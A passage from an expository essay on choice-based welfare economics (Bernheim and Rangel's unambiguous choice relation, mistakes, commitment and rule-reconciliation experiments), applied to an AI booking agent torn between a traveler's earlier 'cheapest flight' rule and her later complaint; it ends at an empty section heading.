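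Bernheim illustrates the test with hunger. Being hungry when you eat is part of what the meal is like, but being hungry when you order is a condition of the choice. The same distinction applies to the traveler's tiredness. Two stops are worse at the end of an exhausting day than on a quiet Tuesday, so the agent should include the exhausting day in its description of flight A. Her tiredness while she decides is ancillary. Some apparent conflicts will disappear once the agent gets this right. For example, if in January she was picturing the quiet Tuesday, she never ranked the exhausting version of A above B.

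We could describe the options as "A chosen in January" and "A chosen in March", without mentioning who chooses. The agent would then have a choice to follow at each date, and it would be right to buy A if it happened to book in January and B if it happened to book in March. Bernheim and Rangel point out that nobody working on choice over time adopts this standard. Bernheim finds it peculiar to suppose that a person's well-being should depend on when a planner chooses for her, particularly since she may not know the date.

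Analysts may still disagree about where to draw the line, but they can calculate P* wherever they draw it. Their answers will differ, and everyone can see that the difference comes from where they drew the line.

### A user who cares who decides

According to the delegation argument, if an agent is to use a person's own choices as guidance, it has to leave "chosen by me" out of the description of the options. Being the one who chooses may still matter to her. *Decisions with Endogenous Frames*, a paper critical of this literature, argues that frames matter for welfare even though the person can't control them at the moment of choosing.

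Suppose a user buys her father a birthday present every year and always picks a book over a watch, because picking a book takes thought and she enjoys giving him that thought. P* ranks the book above the watch. This year she is busy and asks her agent to buy something. A book the agent picked wouldn't reflect her own thought, so she might now prefer to send the watch. An agent that followed P* would still be very confident in buying the book, but her record gives no evidence about which gift she would want the agent to pick, because all her past choices were between a book and a watch she would pick herself.

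In a similar problem described by Bernheim, Norman is on a diet and gets irritated when he has to turn down tempting food, so his enjoyment of lunch depends on what else was on the menu. If someone else orders him a salad, he doesn't have to refuse the pasta. In a town with one restaurant, Norman never chooses between being served a salad with no alternatives and being served pasta with no alternatives, so a planner cannot learn from his past orders which to pick for him. A planner would have the same trouble with Bernheim's man who splits a prize fairly to avoid guilt.

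Unlike someone living under a planner, a user can decide what to delegate. If she delegates flights but keeps presents for herself, the agent can learn something about which choices she wants to make. This doesn't fully solve the problem, because an instruction to "buy the watch" reflects her own choice and doesn't show which present she would like someone else to pick. For a user like her, P* at best ranks what she would choose, which may differ from what she would like the agent to choose. The difference is probably small for flights. How much people generally care about who decides is an empirical question, but the theory assumes an answer.

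### Choosing now and choosing ahead

Economists often explain reversals over time with quasi-hyperbolic discounting. At time t, the person values a stream of outcomes at

u(t) + β[δu(t+1) + δ²u(t+2) + …]

Here δ is ordinary patience, and β, which is below 1, is an extra discount on everything that isn't happening now. In an example with β = 0.5 and δ = 1, she chooses between 10 at one date and 15 a period later.

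| When she chooses | Value of 10 | Value of 15 | She takes |
|---|---|---|---|
| On the day the 10 is due | 10 | 0.5 × 15 = 7.5 | 10 |
| One period ahead | 0.5 × 10 = 5 | 0.5 × 15 = 7.5 | 15 |

She takes the 10 if she chooses on the day, but prefers to wait if she chooses in advance, because both payments are then in the future and β shrinks them by the same factor.

Our traveler could be like this if avoiding the two stops is worth $50 to her, a benefit she gets during the flight, and the extra $80 is due on next month's card bill. In March she compares 50 with 0.5 × 80 = 40 and wants B. In January she compares 0.5 × 50 = 25 with 40 and wants A. She would pay up to $50 extra in January and up to $100 in March, which is the range we used above. Her choice changes even though she hasn't changed or learned anything new between the two months.

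If her choices on both dates count, P* leaves 10 and 15 unranked. The later payment would have to exceed 20 to rank above the 10, because she would not wait for less on the day. She would never wait for a payment below 10. Many economists who use this model judge welfare by δ alone, which favors 15 over 10 and, in our case, A over B. This in effect discards the choice she makes on the day. Bernheim and Rangel reply that one could equally discard the choice made ahead, on the ground that people appreciate a reward properly only when it is in front of them.

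The ranking gets much coarser if we also count decisions she makes in stages. Suppose that in period 1 she can either lock in $10 for period 3 or keep a claim to $11 in period 3. In period 2 she can swap the claim for $6, paid immediately. She knows she would swap, since 6 is more than 0.5 × 11 = 5.5. So in period 1 she compares 0.5 × 10 = 5 with 0.5 × 6 = 3, and locks in the $10. She has chosen $10 when $11 in the same period was available, so P* can no longer rank $11 above $10.

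Bernheim acknowledges this kind of result. He replies that anyone uncomfortable with it is implicitly judging that such staged decisions shouldn't count, and ought to say so and remove them. That seems fair, but it means that counting every situation is not a safe default for a cautious analyst. The effect is large even when β is close to 1. With daily periods, β = 0.95 and δ = 1, a benefit 30 days away would have to be more than four and a half times as large as one today to rank above it.

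### Choice with frames

Salant and Rubinstein (2008), in *(A, f)*, independently developed a very similar framework. They write a choice problem as a menu A and a frame f. The frame is something observable that affects the choice but would be irrelevant to a rational assessment of the options. Their examples include the order of a list, the default option, and the number of options a person has the attention to consider.

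Salant and Rubinstein study a ranking that uses only choices from pairs, placing one option above another if the person picks the first over the second in every frame. For our three flights, this gives the same answer as P*. In general it ranks at least as many options as P*, because it ignores what people choose from larger menus, but for the same reason it can contain cycles. With a, b and c above, it puts a over b, b over c and c over a, even when we know the choice from the full menu. To get a transitive ranking, Salant and Rubinstein assume that in each frame the person chooses by a fixed ordering. They also assume that if she would pick x from each of two menus, perhaps in different frames, then in some frame she would pick x from the two menus combined.

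Salant and Rubinstein are more doubtful than Bernheim and Rangel about inferring welfare from any of this, partly because people's attention is limited. Suppose an app lists flights by price, in the order A, C, B. Our traveler now prefers B to A and A to C in every month, but when she is busy she looks only at the top of the list. One night A has sold out. If she looks at one flight she takes C, and if she looks at both she takes B. Neither P* nor the ranking by pairs can then put B above C, although she took C only because she didn't see B. Salant and Rubinstein show that the ranking gives the order in which she notices options the same weight as her preferences. If enough advertisements can make a person take anything, every option is sometimes chosen over every other, and the ranking is empty.

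Bernheim's answer to their related complaint about choices from lists is that they skipped a step. If eye-tracking showed that people miss the flights lower down, an analyst would have grounds for removing the affected choices before calculating P*. He is right that his framework allows this, but the correction in favor of flight B depends on the eye-tracking, so an agent that has only a record of bookings cannot make it.

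### Is the ranking too coarse to use?

The most common complaint about P* is that it leaves too much unranked. Our agent has to book A or B, but P* ranks neither above the other. Bernheim and Rangel answer with a convergence result, which shows that small inconsistencies in a person's choices have only small effects on the ranking. Suppose a person's choices, under every condition, get closer and closer to those of someone who maximizes a single utility function. Then the options that P* ranks above any given option converge to those with higher utility, and the optimal options converge to those that maximize utility.

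Suppose she would pay $78 extra for B in January and $82 in March. If B costs $80 more than A, the two are still unranked, but the agent's choice hardly matters because neither booking loses her more than $2 by either month's valuation. With the earlier range of $50 to $100, booking A costs her $20 by her March valuation, and booking B costs her $30 by her January one. So when the conflict is small, the agent can infer from the result that little is at stake, even if it still can't tell which flight is better. When the conflict is large, the result doesn't help, and Bernheim and Rangel accept that P* may then be extremely coarse.

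Bouacida and Martin found P* less coarse for real people than critics had predicted. They used data from an earlier experiment in which 102 students chose among plans for receiving €48 in installments over nine months. The students faced every possible menu within two sets of four plans, and about half of them made choices that no single ranking could explain. Even for these students, P* ranked 80% of the pairs on average and left only about 1.3 plans per menu as optimal. In the grocery data, everyone was inconsistent, yet P* ranked 99% of the pairs of shopping baskets.

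These figures are encouraging, but they probably overstate how well P* would guide agents. The grocery shoppers faced few of the possible menus, so they had few chances to contradict a ranking, and Bouacida and Martin acknowledge that this inflates the count. The students did face every menu, but their conflicts came from differences between menus. None of them had to choose from the same menu once in the abstract and again when tired and stranded, and conflicts between those two choices are the sort that bring a user back to complain.

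Sometimes a coarse ranking is good enough for the decision. Bernheim, Fradkin and Popov studied which contribution rate should be the default in employees' retirement plans. In ordinary conditions employees behave as if opting out of the default were extremely burdensome, but under other conditions the apparent burden would be tiny. The best default depended surprisingly little on which conditions counted, because only the people who opt out bear the burden, and they tend to be those for whom it is small.

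In the flight case, however, the January and March valuations fall on opposite sides of the fare difference, so P* doesn't rank A against B. Bernheim says that admitting such ambiguity is intellectually honest, and that anyone who wants a sharper answer should reconsider which choices deserve to count. This is good advice for an economist writing a report. An agent has less time when flight B has two seats left, but it also has to decide which choices should count, and it can't decide that from the choices alone. To rank A against B, it needs some reason to think that she was mistaken in January or is mistaken now.

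## Which choices to set aside as mistaken

Dropping either month's choices allows the unambiguous choice relation, P*, to rank flights A and B, but which flight ranks higher depends on which month is dropped. Getting a clear ranking is therefore no reason to drop one month rather than the other, and an agent that drops whichever month it finds inconvenient is ranking the flights itself.

Many economists would have the agent ignore the user's mistakes, meaning the choices that go against her true preferences. Bernheim points out that this quickly becomes circular, because we would then have to learn her true preferences from the choices that are not mistakes.

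### What counts as a mistake

Bernheim and Rangel avoid the circularity by looking at what the person understood. They call a choice situation suspect if she thought she was choosing from a different set of options than the one she faced. She may have noticed only some of the options, forgotten a relevant fact, or wrongly predicted what an option would lead to. A mistake is a choice in a suspect situation that conflicts with her choices in situations that aren't suspect. She was wrong about the options, but her choice may have been sensible given what she believed.

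American visitors to Britain suffer many injuries and deaths because they step into the road after looking only to the left, although they know traffic comes from the right. Nobody supposes they enjoy looking left or want a bus to hit them. Bernheim says he would pull such a pedestrian back, and expects the pedestrian would thank him rather than accuse him of suppressing a preference. The step can be called a mistake because the pedestrian wasn't attending to the traffic and because he lets the bus pass when he does look both ways. An observer can check both facts without assuming anything about what the pedestrian wants.

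When someone misunderstands their options, their choice is a poor guide to what they want, though they may still have chosen the right thing. Bernheim imagines Norma, who must pick one of two closed boxes. The red one holds apples and the yellow one pears. She looked inside earlier but now misremembers the pears as bananas, which she prefers to apples, so she picks yellow. We can't infer from her choice how she ranks apples and pears. She may also prefer pears to apples, so her choice is a mistake only if she would take the red box after looking again. An observer can set her choice aside knowing only that she had forgotten the pears, without finding out that she expected bananas.

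This test applies to what the traveler believes about the options, not to how much she cares about each feature. Bernheim, Lucia and colleagues (2026), in *When Are Decisions Improvable?*, discuss the claim that people who drink a lot of soda give too little weight to their health. Evidence that they overlook the health risks or have false beliefs about them can support this claim. But if someone knows all the consequences and still thinks the drink is worth it, no further fact will prove her wrong. Likewise, if the traveler knows that B costs her $80 more and still wants it, the agent has no grounds for treating her choice as a mistake, even if it would rather she saved the money.

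### Grounds for dropping January or March

"Trust my January rule" means setting aside her March complaint, so anyone who defends it on these grounds must show that she misunderstood something in March. She might have misread the fare for B or assumed the airline would pay the difference. Being tired and stranded makes such an error worth looking for, but doesn't show that she made one. Anyone who defends "Trust my March complaint" needs the same kind of evidence about January, for instance that she didn't know the cheapest flight could have two stops.

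Bernheim and Rangel give an example of good evidence that a choice was mistaken. A person picks x when someone describes the options aloud, and y when part of the description is in writing. If we learn that the room was dark, or that the person is blind, we can follow the choice of x without having any view about x and y. In earlier work on addiction, they argued that cues associated with a drug cause a malfunction in the brain system that forecasts rewards, so choices made around those cues shouldn't count. Bernheim warns against extending this argument to everyone who plans one thing and does another, because it depends on a particular mechanism in the brain. Nobody has found a similar malfunction behind a preference for nonstop flights, so the argument gives no reason to set that preference aside.

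When the evidence is only suggestive, they would mark the situation as provisionally suspect and let others compare the rankings with and without it. In our flights example the ranking changes completely, so provisionally deleting the situation settles very little.

We could also judge choices by coherence, keeping those that fit together and ignoring isolated anomalies. This requires deciding how large a group of choices must be before it counts, since any single choice is coherent by itself. Coherence also doesn't determine whether to set aside the traveler's January choices or her March choices, because the choices within each month agree with one another.

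Bernheim and Rangel make more progress in a savings model with a quasi-hyperbolic consumer like the one described earlier. They set aside decisions made in stages and keep those in which she chooses a whole plan at one moment. The optimal plans are then exactly the ones she would choose at the first moment, even though the analysis still includes her later viewpoints.

For example, with the numbers used earlier, the traveler prefers A to B in January by 15. If she could also give up a $4 coffee in January, she would choose A without the coffee over B with it. She can make that comparison only in January, because by March she has either drunk the coffee or not. No March choice can contradict it, so "A without the coffee" ranks above "B with the coffee", and B is no longer optimal on any menu that includes "A without the coffee".

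So her January choice takes priority because of what she can still change at each date, which is no evidence that she judges better in January. The result also requires that she can make small trades between periods. By March the coffee is in the past, and the agent has to pick A or B with everything else fixed. She can compare A and B in both months, and they are unranked again.

Asking her which choice to follow wouldn't settle which one is the better guide to her welfare, and Bernheim and Rangel reject using such choices about choices for that purpose. Suppose the agent had asked in December, "If your rule and your later wishes conflict, which should I follow?", and she had said the rule. She would have given that answer from a distance, just as she made the rule, so it can't show that distance improves her judgment. Asking her at the gate would only have her repeat the March choice.

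Formally, the December answer is one more choice situation, so it can't sharpen P* on its own. The ranking gets sharper only if we also drop the choice she rejected, which assumes that choices about choices have more authority than ordinary ones. To defend that assumption by appealing to her choices, we would need a choice about choices about choices, and so on without end. The levels might also contradict one another. Her answer would matter a great deal as permission, since she can tell an agent which of her instructions to obey, but it wouldn't show which flight is better for her.

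Bernheim and Rangel also consider favoring simple choices or common ones. "A, or B for $80 more?" is an easier question than what to do about every future cancellation, so favoring simple choices supports her March choice if she really faced that easier question then. But a ranking built only from choices between pairs can be circular. Going by what she usually chooses is even harder, because counting every week between January and March as a separate situation can inflate the number of situations at will. She may also see most clearly in a rare situation, such as an evening stranded at an airport, when she knows what another connection is like.

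### Testing the tests

Misunderstanding therefore looks like the most promising reason to set a choice aside, provided someone can detect it. Bernheim and colleagues compared three ways of detecting bad choices in experiments with more than 4,000 people and 74,000 decisions. They looked for improvable choices, meaning those that a planner would make differently if the planner had the same information, fully knew the person's aims and optimized perfectly. This category is broader than mistakes. For example, our traveler's rule was improvable because it left out the exception for nonstops, but the exception was worth only $2.50 per cancellation, so the rule was arguably not a mistake.

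In the risky tasks, people chose between a sure sum and a bag of tickets that gave them some chance of winning $30. The sure sum was $1 above the bag's average payout about half the time and $1 below it the rest, so someone who cared only about averages would take it in about half the tasks. People took it about three-quarters of the time. They became less cautious when the researchers cut the chance of winning in both options to a fifth of what it had been, a well-known pattern called the common ratio effect. Economists disagree about whether such patterns are preferences or errors.

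The researchers also designed riskless tasks that looked much the same, except that every ticket in a bag paid the same amount. People had to calculate some of the amounts from a formula. One option was always worth more, so the researchers could tell who had chosen badly.

**Characterization assessment** checks whether people understand their options. In the main experiment (999 participants), people filled in a table with the chance and payout of each ticket color. When they did this correctly just before a riskless choice, they picked the larger sum 97% of the time, compared with 65% when the table contained an error. Still, about 25% of the bad choices came from people who had filled in the table correctly. Many of them seem to have avoided the option that needed arithmetic, perhaps because they didn't trust their answer. The researchers expect the method to miss more mistakes in risky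 tasks, where there is more to misunderstand. The method did not suggest that people's caution was an error, since they took the sure sum 75% of the time with a correct table and 67% with an incorrect one.

**Decision confidence** is how confident people say they are in their choice, from 0 to 100. In the risky tasks, people whose confidence was below 50 took the sure sum 43% of the time, compared with 78% for everyone else. If low confidence marks a bad choice, then bad choices were more likely to be risky.

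To see what low confidence meant, Bernheim and colleagues asked 600 new people to rate eight possible reasons for it. For only 22% of the risky choices did a top-rated reason suggest that the person might have chosen badly, for instance by misunderstanding the options. For 87%, a top-rated reason did not suggest this. (The total exceeds 100% because of ties.) The most common of these reasons was that people couldn't be sure what their chosen option would pay. In riskless tasks, a top-rated reason suggested a bad choice 52% of the time, so low confidence means different things in different settings.

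**Pattern matching** means checking whether a puzzling pattern also appears in similar tasks where it can only be an error. When people filled in the tables only after making all their choices, they favored the sure sum in risky tasks and its counterpart in riskless ones, where they should have chosen it 50% of the time. The two patterns looked less alike when the researchers made it easier to see that the riskless tasks involved no risk.

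| Version of the experiment | Took the sure sum, risky tasks | Took its counterpart, riskless tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Tables after all choices | 76% | 64% |
| Table before each choice | 74% | 55% |
| No tables, but a reminder that there is no risk | 77% | 56% |

The tables show that people described at least one option as risky in 12% of riskless tasks. In those cases, they chose the counterpart of the sure sum 71% of the time, compared with 53% when they recognized that there was no risk. Much of the match therefore came from people who misread the task and applied their ordinary caution to it. Their caution was an error in the riskless task, but that doesn't show that caution is an error when the risk is real.

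Bernheim and colleagues conclude that confidence ratings and pattern matching, at least in their current form, are not reliable enough to catch what the tables miss. They worry more about false alarms than about misses, because another test may still catch a bad choice that one test misses, while a false alarm leads the analyst to overrule someone for no good reason.

Enke and Graeber (2026), whose own research uses ratings of this kind, responded to a draft of the paper in *A Note on “When Are Decisions Improvable?”*. They doubted that people had misread the confidence question, because not knowing what a bag will pay may make it hard to decide which option one prefers. They repeated the survey with 206 people and added a question for those who gave not knowing the payout as a reason. In 74% of the answers where it was the top reason, people said that not knowing the payout made them unsure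 which option they preferred. In the rest, they said only that they didn't know how much they would get.

This is fairly good evidence that low confidence is often about the decision, but one result fits less well. Bernheim and colleagues estimate that people were unsure mainly for this reason in 50% of cases when they took the gamble but only 26% when they took the sure sum. If having a gamble among the options makes choosing hard, we would expect a smaller gap, although people who found the choice easy may have been more likely to take the sure sum.

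The two sides are closer on how to use the confidence ratings. Enke and Graeber say that, as far as they know, nobody proposed confidence as a general detector of mistakes. They suggest that an unsure person may be responding reasonably to imperfect information about her own preferences. A planner who fully knew those preferences could improve on her choice, but one as unsure of them as she is could not. An AI agent is usually closer to the second position.

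So the agent learns little by asking the traveler how sure she is that she wanted B. If she answers "sixty percent," she might have misread the fare, expect B to be delayed, or hardly care which flight she takes. The agent would learn more by asking what she thinks B costs.

### Does an earlier commitment deserve priority?

There may be a reason to follow the January rule even if she misunderstood nothing in March. She may have made it to restrain herself, and people who do that seem to know something about their weaknesses. Economists who judge welfare by a person's long-run plans would favor the January rule for roughly this reason. Bernheim doubts that they are right in general, because many cultures value living in the moment and people tend to regret having worked too hard. He also wonders whether these economists are successful workaholics who think everyone else should be more like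 them.

Carrera, Royer and colleagues (2022) tested whether taking up a commitment shows self-knowledge in *Who Chooses Commitment?*. They offered members of a gym in the American Midwest a choice between $80 and $80 only if they came at least 12 times in the next four weeks. The conditional offer can never pay more, so the usual explanation for accepting it is that people want to push themselves to exercise. Of the 1,248 participants, 49% took it. Among those offered other targets, 64% accepted a minimum of 8 visits and 32% a minimum of 16.

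The researchers also offered people $80 to come *fewer* than 8, 12 or 16 times, and between 27% and 34% accepted. Nearly half of those who took a contract to go more also took the contract to go less at the same threshold, which a desire for self-control can't explain. If the two decisions were unrelated, we would expect only about a third of them to take both.

Carrera and colleagues think that some people misjudge what unfamiliar contracts are worth, and that others like to say yes or feel pressure to. Such errors don't cancel out when the choice is yes or no. If 5% of people want a contract and each person has a 10% chance of giving the wrong answer, about 14% will take it (0.9 × 5% + 0.1 × 95%), and most of them won't want it.

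The gym members did have some self-knowledge. The researchers estimate, from what members would pay for attendance bonuses, that members valued getting their future selves to the gym at $1.78 per extra visit. But this value was only weakly related to who took the contracts. When the researchers showed people their past attendance and told them that members tend to overestimate future visits, fewer people took contracts to go more. If self-knowledge were driving the demand, we would expect more people to take them.

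The 12-visit gym contract added about 3.5 visits among those who wanted it, but 35% of the people who took it up missed the target. Carrera and colleagues estimate average losses of $7.91, $18.69 and $10.51 for people who took the 8-, 12- and 16-visit contracts. They calculated these losses by the standard of people's long-run plans, which favors commitment. John's *When Commitment Fails* also presents evidence that people frequently choose the wrong commitment contract and argues that this can harm them.

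The fact that someone made a commitment is weak evidence that it was wise, but these results don't show that every commitment is noise. Just over half of those who took a contract to go more turned down the matching contract to go less, and some of them may have known what they were doing. Carrera and colleagues also say that their results may not hold for other behavior or other contracts.

It matters how the traveler's rule came about. If a set-up screen offered "always book the cheapest" and she tapped yes, she may resemble the gym members. The agent could apply the same test by finding out whether she would also have tapped yes to "always book a nonstop". If so, it can learn very little from the January yes. If she wrote the rule unprompted and added "even if I complain later", she clearly foresaw the conflict. That would be strong evidence of what she authorized and some evidence that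 she understood what she was giving up, though she could still have misjudged how much she would mind.

### A procedure for the flight

The agent can begin by listing the facts each choice depended on. The January choice depended on what she took "cheapest" to mean, including whether she knew that the cheapest seat on her route could have two stops and whether she pictured a price gap as large as $80 or one of $20. The March choice depended on what she thought the alternatives were, including B's price and who would pay the difference.

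The agent should then look for records from before the dispute. If the screen where she wrote the rule showed sample fares with the number of stops, she probably knew about the stops. If she had searched that week with a "nonstop only" filter, she may have assumed that the rule would apply to the same list. The agent can also check whether the message about her March booking gave B's fare or only its departure time.

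The agent can then ask the traveler factual questions before asking which flight she prefers. In Bernheim's example, Norma chooses a box and finds pears in it. If she says she wishes she had picked the red box because she would have been happier with apples, she may simply have changed her mind. If she says she forgot about the pears, thought the box held bananas and would otherwise have picked red, she has identified a misunderstanding and connected it to her choice. Similarly, a traveler who says "I wanted B" may have changed her mind, while one who says "I thought every flight on that route was nonstop, or I'd have asked for one" has identified a misunderstanding. She may say this partly because she hopes for a refund, so a record of her searching for nonstop flights in January would be better evidence.

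The last step is to correct the user's misunderstanding and see whether her choice changes. If she thought the airline was paying for B, she should see the list again with the $80 charged to her.

| What the agent finds | What it sets aside | Ranking of A and B |
|---|---|---|
| In January she thought all the flights were nonstop; in March she understood the options | January | B above A |
| In January she knew about the stops and the likely fares; in March she thought B was free, and she keeps A once she learns the price | March | A above B |
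| She misunderstood the options both times | Both | None until she chooses again with the facts |
| She understood the options both times and changed her mind | Neither | Unranked |
| She says only that she wanted B | Neither, so far | Unranked |

The table leaves out a harder case, in which she knew every fact in January but underestimated how unpleasant two stops would be. Bernheim and Rangel count a wrong forecast of consequences as a failure to understand the options, so this could justify setting aside her January choice. Her March complaint isn't enough evidence of such a mistake, though, because a tired person may overestimate the misery of a connection. Her earlier trips are a better guide. If she has flown with two stops before and, once home and rested, kept booking such flights to save about $80, she knew in January what two stops would be like.

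## Asking people to reconcile a general rule with a particular case

If the traveler had all the facts in both January and March, the agent has no grounds for disregarding either choice. It can still show her the rule and the booking together and ask whether she wants to change one of them. Economists have tried this in the laboratory, using lotteries instead of flights.

### Choosing a rule, breaking it, and seeing the conflict

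Nielsen and Rehbeck (2022), in *When Choices Are Mistakes*, ran the experiment with 110 people, mostly undergraduates at Ohio State University. Participants first looked at rules for choosing between lotteries. Colored circles stood for the lotteries, which could pay from $0 to $30. Under one rule, if a participant took black when black, gray and white were on offer, the researchers would take black for them when only black and gray were. For each rule, participants decided whether to let it make a choice for them or to make that choice themselves. The researchers paid each participant for one randomly selected decision, so participants had a reason to answer honestly.

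Six of the rules were standard axioms of decision theory. Another six were their opposites, such as taking gray from the pair after taking black from all three. Nobody should want the opposites, so they show how many people will agree to a rule regardless of its content. Participants chose the standard rules about 85% of the time and the opposites about 10% of the time.

They then made 33 choices between lotteries that the researchers had picked because people tend to break the axioms on them. Choosing a rule didn't make people more likely to follow it. Those who had chosen a rule broke it 30% of the time, compared with 24% for those who had turned it down, a difference that could be chance.

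Finally, whenever people broke a rule they had chosen, they saw the rule next to their choices, with a note on what they would have picked under the rule. They could drop the rule, change their choices, do both, or leave both as they were.

| Response to the conflict | Standard rules (468 violations) | Opposite rules (124 violations) |
|---|---|---|
| Changed the choices to fit the rule | 47% | 20% |
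| Dropped the rule | 13% | 35% |
| Left the conflict in place | 37% | 33% |
| Made some other change | 3% | 11% |

Nielsen and Rehbeck call a violation a mistake if the person would not stand by it once she understood what the rule implied. By that standard, people had chosen by mistake in 47% of the violations and had endorsed the rule by mistake in 13%.

The 37% are harder to interpret. Some of these people were probably tired. In a version of the experiment where participants faced more conflicts, they left 33% unresolved at the first opportunity and 65% at the last. But leaving a conflict alone can also be sensible. Nielsen and Rehbeck cite an argument by Gilboa, Postlewaite and Schmeidler that people naturally run into cases where a rule they like conflicts with a choice they like, and that they can side with either one without giving up the other in general.

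On average, people went back to the rule more than three times as often as they dropped it, which seems to favor the January rule, but the results differed greatly from rule to rule.

### Which rules people return to

Bayle, Dubois and Varaine (2026), in *Reconsidering mistakes*, reanalyzed the data. The original test treated every violation as a separate piece of evidence, which gave more weight to people who broke many rules and to rules with many test questions. Bayle and colleagues corrected for this as far as they could and looked at each rule separately. People still preferred all six standard rules to their opposites, but they were reliably more likely to revise toward the standard rule than toward its opposite for only two of the six.

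One rule was **independence of irrelevant alternatives**. A person who chooses x from x, y and z also chooses x when only x and y are available. If the traveler would choose flight A over B and C, she should still choose A after C sells out, because she was never going to take C.

The other was **transitivity**, which means that if she takes x over y and y over z, she takes x over z. So if she takes A over B and B over C, she should take A over C.

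The evidence was much weaker for the **independence axiom**, which despite its name is a different rule. It says that if she prefers p to q, she also prefers a gamble between p and some third thing r to the same gamble between q and r:

p ≻ q implies λp + (1 − λ)r ≻ λq + (1 − λ)r

Here λ is the chance of getting p or q. If she prefers A to B, for example, she should prefer a coin toss between A and C to a coin toss between B and C. Nielsen and Rehbeck had tested this axiom on another 500 people online. When these people broke the axiom, they changed their choices to fit it 31% of the time, the same rate at which they changed their choices to fit its opposite when they broke that. Some of them may have changed their choices just to make them consistent.

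A weak result for a rule doesn't show that people reject it. Few people had chosen the opposite rules, so some of the comparisons rest on very few cases. For the rule "choose the same thing if asked again", people revised toward the rule in 79% of violations, but there were only seven violations of its opposite. Bayle and colleagues accept that this rule needs a larger sample. They are more confident that people who break the independence axiom reject it, but they also suggest that people may fail to recognize violations of complicated rules. An agent would need to know which explanation was right, because it should drop a rule the user rejects but explain one she has misunderstood.

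Bayle and colleagues also ran a new experiment on independence of irrelevant alternatives with 451 people online. In it, 78% chose the rule and 51% chose its opposite. So at least 29% chose both rules, which always give contradictory instructions, much as some gym members took opposite contracts. On average, people who broke the rule corrected 21% of their violations, compared with 7% for the opposite rule. The same calculation on the original laboratory data gives 71% and 17%. So people do tend to return to the rule, but the tendency was much weaker online, and a user tapping through an app is probably more like the online participants.

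### When people have a reason to break the rule

People may also break a rule on purpose. In two recent experiments that Bayle and colleagues discuss, Humphrey and Kruse gave each participant an argument against their choice and then let them choose again. Many people still violated the independence axiom after reading the argument for it. Slovic and Tversky found the same in 1974, but with only 29 people and no money at stake.

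Herweg, Hippel and colleagues (2026), in *Axiom Preferences and Choice Mistakes under Risk*, suspected that Nielsen and Rehbeck had made the axioms look more appealing than they were. Almost any rule looks sensible next to its opposite, and "decision rule" sounds like something people should obey. In their own experiment, at the University of Bonn, they left out the opposite rules and called the axioms "choice assistants".

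They also used lotteries that gave people a reason to break the rules. In one pair, the first lottery had a 20% chance of €30 and a 42% chance of €9, while the second had a 20% chance of €30 and a 38% chance of €9. The first is slightly better, so choosing the second violates an axiom called first-order stochastic dominance. But the researchers matched the outcomes so that the first lottery paid nothing whenever the second paid €30, so someone who hates missing out might knowingly choose the second.

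The 237 participants in the main analysis reviewed all their choices under each rule, including rules they had never wanted or broken. Herweg and colleagues called a violation intentional if the participant kept it and ended up not wanting the rule, and a mistake if they corrected it and ended up wanting the rule. Of the violations that fit either definition, about 70% were intentional. The researchers could classify fewer than half of the participants individually. Of those they could classify, 24% never broke a rule, 24% did so only by mistake, and 52% did so intentionally.

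The two studies counted different people, so this result contradicts Nielsen and Rehbeck's less than it seems to. Someone who never wanted a rule, broke it and then clicked through the review without changing anything would count as intentional in Bonn but would be left out of Nielsen and Rehbeck's figures. When Herweg and colleagues kept only the people who had wanted the rule at the start, the intentional share fell by about 30 percentage points for each axiom, to 13% for dominance, 43% for transitivity and 63% for branch independence, which is related to the independence axiom.

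Our traveler wrote her own rule, so the second set of figures suits her case better. Those figures give the agent little reason to assume either that she made a mistake in March or that she meant to override her January rule.

In the Bonn experiment, the display also affected whether people broke dominance. When it lined up the outcomes of the two lotteries, 52% of participants broke dominance at least once, but nobody did in a further group of 112 who saw the same lotteries as plain lists of payoffs and probabilities. For the other axioms, though, most classifiable violations were intentional under either display.

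### Comparing two choices without stating a rule

A general rule can be appealing just because it is simple and looks official. *Reconsidering Risk Aversion* (Benjamin, Fontana and Kimball, 2020) avoided this problem by never showing people a rule. The study asked 596 Cornell students to make hypothetical retirement investments and presented the same decision in several ways. For example, students might see a gamble in two stages and later see a single gamble with the same overall chances.

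When a student's two choices differed, the researchers showed both on one screen. They asked whether the situations were different enough for both choices to make sense, or whether the choices should be the same. Students who said "the same" could then settle on either option, or change their minds and keep both choices or swap them.

The researchers mixed in pairs where the student's choices already agreed, to see whether students would change an answer just because they were asked about it. The 237 students who returned for another session a few weeks later revised 46.0% of the inconsistent pairs and only 1.9% of the consistent ones. Over the two sessions, inconsistencies fell from 22.4% to 8.4% of those possible. One kind of inconsistency, choosing differently depending on whether the student had earlier turned down a safe investment, didn't decline, perhaps because of regret.

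Of the students who revised their choices, 46% said they had made a mistake when they first chose, but 38% chose "Answering all of these questions made me change what I want." An agent should distinguish between these two reasons. If the traveler says she made a mistake in January, that is evidence about what she wanted then. If the questions changed her mind, her new answer can guide the next booking but gives an auditor little evidence about the last one. Among students who kept different choices, 57% said the situations really were different, and 25% said some of the options were equally good to them.

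It is less clear that the revised choices were closer to what students really wanted. If they were, we would expect the choices from the two sessions to agree more after reconsideration than before. Among students who faced the same amounts of money both times, agreement rose only slightly, from 72.5% to 77.7%.

Benjamin and colleagues also warn that people's revised choices can be worse than their original ones when a temptation is getting closer. They trust their method most for abstract choices that people make in a deliberative state of mind. A tired traveler at an airport is not in that state, so the agent would do better to ask her about the rule a few days later.

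### Preferring to choose by rule

Halevy and Mayraz (2020), in *Identifying Rule-Based Rationality*, found that many people like rules for reasons other than saving effort. If saving effort were the only reason, an agent could reasonably trust a particular choice over a rule whenever the two conflicted. The study's 324 participants divided a budget among shares in two, three or six imaginary companies. Each company was equally likely to win, and only shares in the winner paid out. Participants handled ten of these problems one at a time and another ten by designing an investment rule, such as "spend the same amount on every company." They then chose which method to use for ten more.

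Two-thirds of people chose to use a rule, though the share was 79% among online workers and only 49% among students in the laboratory. People don't seem to have chosen rules to save effort. With more companies, choosing case by case took longer and people's choices became less consistent, but the share preferring a rule stayed about the same (68% with two companies and 70% with six). The share also didn't fall significantly when people who wanted a rule had to design a new one from scratch. The best predictor of choosing a rule was how well people said they understood the tool for designing rules.

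Halevy and Mayraz think some people choose by rule because they have no complete ranking of the options. If the traveler is like that, "the cheapest one" may be how she chooses flights, and there may be no more detailed preference for the agent to uncover.

Their design tool also showed people, as they wrote a rule, what it would do in each of the ten problems. An agent could have done the same in January by showing the traveler what "the cheapest one" would have booked after ten real cancellations on her route. If one of those cancellations had resembled the night in March, she might have added an exception for two stops.

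### A protocol for the agent

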